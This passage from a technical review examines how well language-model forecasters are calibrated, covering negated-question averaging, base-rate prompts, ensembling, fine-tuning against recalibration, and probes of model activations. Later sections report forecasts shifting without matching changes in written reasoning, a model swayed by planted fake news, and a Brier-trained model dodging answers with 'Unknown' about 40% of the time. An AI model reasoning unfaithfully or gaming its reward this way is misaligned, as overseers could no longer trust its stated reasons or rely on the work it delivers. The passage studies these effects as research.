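Combining the two approaches helped slightly. Applying the calibrator to the fine-tuned model's forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.137 to 0.132 and raised the AUC from 0.677 to 0.694. Platt scaling made the fine-tuned model's Brier score slightly worse, which suggests that fine-tuning had already made the simple corrections.

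### Asking both ways

Yes-saying can be removed without any resolved questions. One asks for the probability of an event and of its opposite, subtracts the second answer from 1, and averages the two. In the notation of the negated-pair test,

$$\frac{P(A)+1-P(\text{not }A)}{2}=\frac{(q+m+s)+(q+m-s)}{2}=q+m$$

Combining the two answers cancels the yes-saying $s$ but leaves the error $m$ about the event. The earlier answers of 45% and 65% combine to give 40%, which an intercept of −0.44 would then lower to the true chance of 30%. Combining the answers before recalibrating is safer than recalibrating alone, because the remaining error lowers one answer by as much as it raises the other.

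The risk is that the answer to the negated question may be much worse than the original. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two forecasts for the same event, the Brier score of their average is

$$\frac{\mathrm{BS}_1+\mathrm{BS}_2}{2}-\frac14\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_{1,i}-p_{2,i})^2$$

Two forecasts of similar quality are therefore better when averaged, but a bad enough second forecast cancels the benefit.

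Paleka and colleagues tested a similar method on GPT-4o-mini with questions written from news articles. They averaged the log-odds of the two forecasts instead of the probabilities, which gives almost the same result (39.9% in the example). The share of negated pairs that failed their consistency test fell from 43% to 33%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.204. Repeating the procedure up to four times reduced the failures to 9%, but the Brier score was still 0.201.

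When they combined each question with a paraphrase instead, the score improved to 0.176, so asking twice was not the problem. By the formula above, which is only approximate for log-odds, the forecasts from the negated questions must have scored about 0.22 or worse, possibly because the model sometimes overlooked the negation. If it answers 10% to both an event and its opposite, the second answer implies 90% for the event, and a good forecast of 10% becomes an uninformative average of 50%. Paleka and colleagues call these runs preliminary, and newer models may handle negation better.

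In Pratt and colleagues' results for PaLM 2, the model's lean toward no happened to offset its overestimate of how often events occur. Averaging over the reversed questions would have removed only the lean, leaving the forecasts about 7 points too high. The reversed forecasts were also much less accurate than the originals. According to the formula, averaging could have improved on the originals only if the two forecasts for an event typically differed by more than about 34 points.

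### Reminders about base rates

The easiest correction is to put advice in the prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 pieces of advice with a plain request for a probability. It tested GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. The table shows selected changes in the Brier score from the paper's main analysis, which adjusts for question difficulty. Negative numbers are improvements.

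| Advice | Change in Brier score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.3% |
| In how many of 100 similar cases would it happen? | −0.014 | 42.7% |
| Start from the historical frequency | −0.011 | 42.8% |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 43.5% |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 45.8% |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 | 47.0% |

The two base-rate prompts were among the best, but only the two harmful effects in the table were statistically significant in this analysis. In a simpler analysis, both base-rate prompts were significantly better than the control, by 0.019 and 0.016. That analysis treats about 390 forecasts as independent, although they concern only 100 questions.

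The published p-values for the main analysis appear to include the correction for multiple comparisons twice. With a single correction, the p-value for the best prompt is 0.13, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. An improvement of 0.014 would be about 6% of the models' average Brier score, roughly half of what fine-tuning achieved in the scoring-rule study. The evidence that base-rate prompts help is therefore suggestive but weak.

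The 37 prompts also moved the forecasts very little. The average forecast ranged from 42.7% to 47.9% across prompts, and no prompt lowered it by more than 2.6 points. In a second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, combining the two base-rate prompts lowered the average forecast to 38.4% but improved the Brier score by only 0.004 over the control. No combination was significantly better than the control, and one prompt written by superforecasters worsened the Brier score by 0.023.

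The three anti-bias prompts addressed overconfidence, anchoring and round numbers, so none of them tested a warning against yes-saying. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging, so they preferred statistical corrections. In Lu and Zhang's experiment with generated news articles, Qwen's average forecast rose by 7 points even though the prompt stressed base rates.

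### Averaging forecasts

Averaging removes errors that differ between forecasts. If $K$ models have mean biases $b_1,\dots,b_K$, the mean bias of their average forecast is exactly

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k$$

Averaging the forecasts of several models can improve accuracy, but it does not reduce a bias they all share, because the bias of the average equals the average of the models' biases. The average forecast of the three models in Spiro's study would be 11.0 points too high. It would still have a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the 0.161 of the best single model, even though the models' errors are strongly correlated.

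Averaging forecasts from several models can partly cancel their biases if some models lean toward yes and others toward no. In Cho and Koshiyama's results, GPT-5.4's lean toward yes and Claude Sonnet 4.6's lean toward no would average to +0.5 points. An ensemble of models from different developers may therefore be less biased in this way than an ensemble from one developer.

As in the scoring-rule study, combining repeated answers from one model improves the ranking more than the calibration. In the test by Dai and colleagues, averaging ten answers gave Qwen3-32B a higher AUC than the calibrator did, but lowered the ECE only slightly. Platt scaling improved calibration but left the AUC unchanged. It therefore makes sense to use both, as the AIA Forecaster does.

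For that system, the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140 and a single forecast 0.1182. The median and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts did about as well as the full mean. A language model that read the ten forecasts and chose a final probability scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor that could run new searches scored 0.1125, better than the mean. On a separate set of 1,610 forecasting tasks from prediction markets, most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five forecasts.

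Combining different kinds of forecaster can help even when one is clearly worse. On those market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.106.

### Fine-tuning against recalibration

In a fair comparison, researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on a set of resolved questions and use the same questions to recalibrate the forecasts of an unchanged copy. Both copies would then forecast later questions, including some from a source with a different base rate and some in negated form. Neither of the two closest studies meets these conditions. Dai and colleagues compared models trained on different questions, and Turtel and colleagues, in their scoring-rule study, did not recalibrate the starting model's forecasts.

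The published figures from the scoring-rule study still allow a rough estimate. The median of five forecasts from the starting model had a Brier score of 0.1788 and an ECE of 0.1071. Shifting the forecasts in each bin by that bin's error would lower the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE, or 0.0115, to 0.167 or lower. A single forecast from the Brier-trained model scored 0.165. Averaging and recalibration might therefore recover nearly nine tenths of the gain from fine-tuning. This estimate favors averaging and recalibration, because it uses the test outcomes to set the corrections and because the fine-tuned model's forecasts could be averaged too.

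Fine-tuning also takes more computing up front. Training in that study required 51,200 forecasts, eight on each of 6,400 questions, plus the weight updates, whereas recalibration needs only one forecast per question. Making nine extra forecasts on each new question would use up the 44,800 forecasts saved after almost 5,000 questions. Beyond that point, fine-tuning takes less computing, because the computing needed for training doesn't grow with use.

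Many studies don't report these costs. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which none of the eight papers on agents reported what the agents cost to run.

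## What remains miscalibrated after fine-tuning?

In the scoring-rule study, the best fine-tuned runs came close to the lowest calibration error the test could detect. But Turtel and colleagues drew the test questions from the same source as the training questions, with almost the same base rate, and asked about each event in only one direction. Models can look well calibrated under these conditions and still be miscalibrated when the base rate, wording or subject changes.

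### When the share of Yes answers changes

A forecast combines the general frequency of Yes with evidence about the particular case. If a model has learned the frequency from its training questions, its forecasts will be wrong on a set with a different one. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error. Let $\pi$ be the base rate in training and $E$ the evidence in the prompt. A calibrated forecast $p$ then satisfies

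$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{P(E\mid\text{Yes})}{P(E\mid\text{No})}$$

Suppose the base rate changes to $\pi'$ and the evidence behaves as before, so that questions resolving Yes still come with the same kinds of news, and so do questions resolving No. The last fraction then stays the same, and the correct new forecast $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

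If the base rate goes from 27% to 50%, the odds of every forecast must rise by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or 2.70. A forecast of 0.40 becomes 0.64, because its odds rise from 0.67 to 1.80.

| Calibrated forecast, base rate 27% | Correct forecast, base rate 10% | Correct forecast, base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

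Suppose a calibrated model gives 10% to half its questions and 44% to the other half, for an average of 27%. On the set where half the questions resolve Yes, its average forecast would rise only to about 30%, because more of the questions would be ones it gives 44%. Its mean bias would be −20 points, even though it was perfectly calibrated on the original set.

The formula is exact when someone selects questions by their outcome. For example, dropping 63% of the No questions at random raises the base rate from 27% to 50%. Writing questions from newspapers has a similar effect. Forecasters can't detect this selection from the text of a question, so they need to know the new base rate to correct for it. For the shift from 27% to 50%, they can then use Platt scaling to add 0.99 to the log-odds.

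The formula overcorrects if the new questions are visibly different. A set might have more Yes answers because it includes more questions whose answer is probably Yes, such as whether a government will still be in office next month. A good forecaster would already give those questions high probabilities, and multiplying the odds by 2.70 would push them too high. Real question sets probably differ in both ways.

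The scoring-rule study hardly tests dependence on the base rate, because its training and test base rates are so close (27.0% and 28.5%). Adjusting for the difference would move a forecast of 0.40 only to 0.42. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the base rate, and they expect the Beta(2,8) reward, which concentrates on low probabilities, to be particularly sensitive to it. This makes sense, because that reward barely rewards a model for distinguishing an 80% chance from a 95% chance, a distinction that matters more where Yes is common.

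Dai and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-32B was much worse calibrated on Kalshi questions than on the main test, which is the clearest sign of a real problem. Yes was probably a far more common outcome on Kalshi, but the questions there also cover different subjects, so the base rate may explain only part of the increase in calibration error.

### Events and their opposites

A model fine-tuned on questions where "Yes" means that something changes could learn that "Yes" is rare instead of learning that change is rare. Both would produce the same forecasts on those questions, so the training questions would not reveal the error. It would appear on questions where "Yes" means no change. Suppose the training base rate is 27% and news multiplies the odds of a ceasefire by 1.8, which raises the forecast to 40%. The forecast for "no ceasefire" should then fall from 73% to 60%. A model that starts every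 question at 27% would instead lower it from 27% to 17%. Its two forecasts would add up to 57% instead of 100%, which is a strong bias toward "No".

The reward doesn't prevent this if it scores only the answer about the ceasefire. Scoring both answers would. For answers $a$ and $b$ to a negated pair, the sum of the two Brier penalties is

$$(a-y)^2+\bigl(b-(1-y)\bigr)^2=\frac{(a+b-1)^2}{2}+\frac{(a-b+1-2y)^2}{2}$$

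The term $(a+b-1)^2/2$ is the loss due to the inconsistency. For answers of 40% and 17%, it is 0.092. It is the same whether or not the event happens, so developers could penalize it even on questions that haven't resolved yet, although a model could avoid that penalty by answering 50% to everything.

OpenForecaster is the trained model with the most detailed consistency results. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained it from Qwen3-8B on 52,183 questions generated from news articles, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit. The model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier term. Training ended with about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where the reward was the Brier score alone. The paper then ran the ten consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues on the model, using questions about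 events up to 2028.

Violations fell by 44% on the measure based on a trader's guaranteed profit and by 19% on a second, statistical measure, according to the main text. The detailed results in the appendix show smaller improvements of 15% and 4%, and the averages of the ten individual checks are consistent with these smaller figures. The negation check worsened most. Its average violation rose from 0.043 to 0.063 (46%) on the profit measure and from 0.198 to 0.271 (37%) on the statistical one. Without the negation check, the overall improvements would have been 25% and 9%.

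For two answers near 50%, a profit-based violation of 0.043 means that their sum misses 100% by about 21 points, and one of 0.063 means about 25 points. The sums could have moved in either direction. They would probably fall below 100% if the model had learned from the Metaculus questions that "Yes" is rare, or if it had become less confident in any statement because its first guess at a free-text question was usually wrong. Alternatively, its answers to negated questions may have become more erratic.

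### Unfamiliar fields

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) tests whether a model trained in some fields of biology is also calibrated in another. Each question states a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug increases a certain gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. The model reads summaries of up to 16 related experiments, but not of the experiment that tested the hypothesis, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

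The questions cover three fields: the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. Each field has 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the hypotheses were true.

The Ibis0 models all started from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two were trained with a Brier reward; one answers immediately and the other reasons first. A third, the classifier, was trained with the log score and calculates a probability from its internal state without writing a number. The table gives averages over the three fields. The calibration error is a version of ECE that doesn't use bins.

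| Model | Brier | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

The untrained models ranked the hypotheses fairly well but scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. This may reflect a reasonable assumption that most hypotheses of this kind are false. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration slightly but worsened their ranking. Platt scaling brought their calibration close to that of Ibis0, so the clearest advantage of fine-tuning here was better discrimination between true and false hypotheses. Xu and colleagues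 call for comparisons of the two methods using the same data, model and amount of computing.

Igoe and colleagues tested transfer by training the classifier on two fields and evaluating it on the third. Reliability is the calibration term of Murphy's decomposition, and a lower value means better calibration.

| Field left out | Brier: untrained | Brier: two other fields | Brier: all three | Reliability: untrained | Reliability: two other fields | Reliability: all three |
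|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Genes needed for survival | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.011 |

Training on the other two fields produced 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability from training on all three. It produced almost none of the improvement in resolution, the term that measures how well forecasts separate true hypotheses from false ones. For drug effects, resolution rose from 0.015 to 0.018 after training on the other two fields, and to 0.047 after training on all three.

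Calibration was still poor after transfer, although Igoe and colleagues conclude that it transfers between fields and discrimination does not. A reliability of 0.055 for genetic variants means that forecasts typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 23 percentage points. In two of the three fields, the model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

The researchers acknowledge that the balanced questions may also explain much of the transfer. A forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated in all three fields, so a model could have improved just by learning to stay closer to 50%. If only 20% of the hypotheses in the new field were true, a forecast of 60% would have to drop to 27%, and training on balanced fields doesn't teach a model to make that change.

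The loss of discrimination may be partly specific to this dataset. On genetic variants, the classifier trained on all three fields gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it read any evidence. The researchers attribute this to variants that people tend to inherit together, which let the model predict some answers from related variants. A model not trained on genetic variants could not have learned to make these predictions.

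OpenForecaster's training also carried over unevenly between types of question. Training Qwen3-8B only on free-text questions did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and training it only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with free text. The full training did improve the model's calibration on general tests of factual knowledge and science. As with Ibis0, calibration can improve without the model learning more about the subject. For example, when asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence before training. The correct answer was India. During training the model's confidence fell to 60% and then 30%, but its answer was still wrong.

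### What the stated probability leaves out

A fine-tuned model may also fail to use everything it has learned when it states a probability. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another model trained from Qwen3-8B. It answers the same kind of free-text question as OpenForecaster and states its confidence. Its developers used reinforcement learning on outcomes that a program can check. The reward may not have been a proper scoring rule, so the model's errors may differ from those that calibration fine-tuning leaves behind.

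As a model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. Training a probe doesn't change the model. They tried all 36 layers and chose a probe that reads layer 21 late in the model's reasoning. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The results below concern confidence in the model's own answer, so they can't show whether the model leans toward yes.

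| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUC, stated | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe halved the calibration error but was no better than the stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. This shows that the stated confidence was on the wrong scale, but gives little sign that the model had information that its stated confidence left out. The probe was also trained on the outcomes of thousands of questions, and a correction fitted to the stated confidence on those same questions might have worked as well. The researchers did recalibrate the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration on mathematics problems, and the recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe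 (0.125 against 0.143).

The GLM models are better evidence of unused information, because their probes also ranked the answers better. Some of this advantage could come from runs in which the model had already written its answer or a probability before the probe read its activations. Without those runs, the improvement in AUC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a confidence interval for GLM-4.7-Flash that includes zero. Training on forecasts may bring the stated confidence closer to the information in the activations, but a proper test would compare the same model before and after training.

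Longer reasoning is unlikely to fix the confidence scale. The researchers made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer without reasoning. Its confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its confidence with and without reasoning across the test questions. It gave the same answer as it did with reasoning 67% of the time, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The version of Ibis0 that answered immediately also had a better Brier score than the version that reasoned first.

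### Too much weight on new evidence

Igoe and colleagues also gave the models the experimental results one at a time and compared each change in log-odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a lower slope means they were too large. The slope was 0.13 for the untrained Qwen3 answering immediately, so its changes were about eight times too large. The corresponding Ibis0 model had a slope of 0.89. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so its probabilities would swing too much for someone who asks again whenever there is news.

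The researchers then combined one result that supported a hypothesis with one that counted against it. The joint effect on the log-odds should equal the sum of the separate effects. For the untrained Qwen3, it differed from that sum by enough to move a forecast from 50% to 85%. The difference would move the same forecast to 72% for the classifier and to less than 56% for the two Ibis0 models trained on the Brier reward. Fine-tuning can therefore make forecasts more consistent in some ways, although OpenForecaster became less consistent on negated pairs.

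Eternis-Forecaster 8B was also easy to mislead, which suggests that good calibration on genuine news is weak evidence of how a model will handle false reports. When Sarfati and colleagues added one fabricated news article to each of 489 questions, the model's forecast followed the article on 84% of them. The model nearly always cited the article openly.

The effect of removing genuine articles was harder to trace in the model's reasoning. In 460 cases, leaving out one article changed the stated probability by more than five points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. The researchers interpret these cases as hidden influence, and the probe's output usually moved in the same direction as the forecast. But each probability averaged only three answers, so some of the changes may have been due to chance.

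### Errors that averages hide

A calibration curve can lie on the diagonal even if the forecasts are miscalibrated for every kind of question. Suppose a model gives 30% both to events due within a week and to events due within three months, and 20% of the first group and 40% of the second occur. If the groups are the same size, 30% of all the events occur and the errors cancel. A model could easily make this mistake if its forecasts depend too little on the deadline. If an event is equally likely to happen on any day and has a 30% chance of happening within 90 days, it has only a 2.7% chance of happening within seven. The main results of the scoring-rule study pool horizons of 7 to 90 days, so they could hide errors of this kind.

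In the monthly results of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, OpenForecaster's accuracy and Brier score worsened gradually from May to August 2025 but remained better than the original model's. This shows how forecasts worsen as events move further from the model's training data. It doesn't show the effect of the forecast horizon, because the news in the prompts always ended at least a month before the question resolved.

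There is little evidence on how calibration after fine-tuning varies by topic. On questions from the *Guardian*, OpenForecaster's training raised accuracy from 21.7% to 33.3% for world news and left it at 43.2% for sport. There were only 20 questions on world news and 37 on sport, so the difference may be due to chance. These figures also measure accuracy, and calibration could follow a different pattern. Eternis-Forecaster 8B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera, about twice the ECE on its main test set.

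In the biology study, Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.08 on genetic variants but 0.33 on drug effects, a difference hidden by the average over fields. The Ibis0 model that answered immediately had errors of only 0.02 to 0.05 across the three fields, but it had trained on all of them.

Sarfati and colleagues show that Eternis-Forecaster's calibration varied greatly with its stated confidence. It was nearly calibrated below 50%, but its forecasts at 75% confidence were right 44% of the time, and those at 93% were right 70% of the time. These errors of 31 and 23 points are much larger than its overall ECE of 0.093 would suggest.

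Errors close to 0% or 100% are harder to detect. If a model gives 1% to events that happen 3% of the time, then out of 100 such events, three should happen instead of one, a difference that could easily be luck. Even if a tenth of all forecasts had this error, it would add only 0.002 to the ECE. But the log score penalty would be about 16 times as large as for a two-point error near 50%. Someone who bet against these events at the model's odds would risk $99 to win $1, when the fair stake is about $32.

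Training may not fully correct overconfidence in very low forecasts. Turtel and colleagues point out that clipping forecasts at 0.1% weakens the log score's penalty for it. Models that write their probabilities as text also use few distinct values. Igoe and colleagues found fewer than 100 among each such model's 13,056 answers.

### Could training lower the forecasts too far?

Fine-tuning could cause a model that overestimated how often the answer is Yes to underestimate it instead. The scoring-rule study doesn't give the trained models' average forecasts, but their calibration errors set an upper limit on any underestimate. On the study's test questions, the log-trained model could have underestimated by at most about 4 points on average, and the Brier-trained model by at most about 6. Turtel and colleagues ignore the direction of bias when they compare two models, so a model that went from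 10 points too high to 5 points too low would count as less biased.

The Kalshi results are the best indication that a fine-tuned model underestimates the probability of Yes, although they don't include the model's average forecast. The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards can also cause underestimation, because it pushes forecasts for unlikely events toward zero.

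On the biology questions, where the untrained models' probabilities were too low, training raised the average to about 50%. Proper scoring rules therefore don't favor low forecasts in general, and the direction of the change depended on the training questions.

On free-text questions, a model can also become overcautious by declining to guess. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that a model trained with only the Brier reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given at 10% confidence, earns an expected reward of only 0.01, compared with 0 for "Unknown", so training barely favored guessing. Adding a reward for correct answers raised the expected reward for that guess to 0.11 and reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

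The timid forecasts in FutureSearch's audit are a separate matter because they came from Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model. An audit of its worst forecasts can't show which part of its training, if any, made it cautious.
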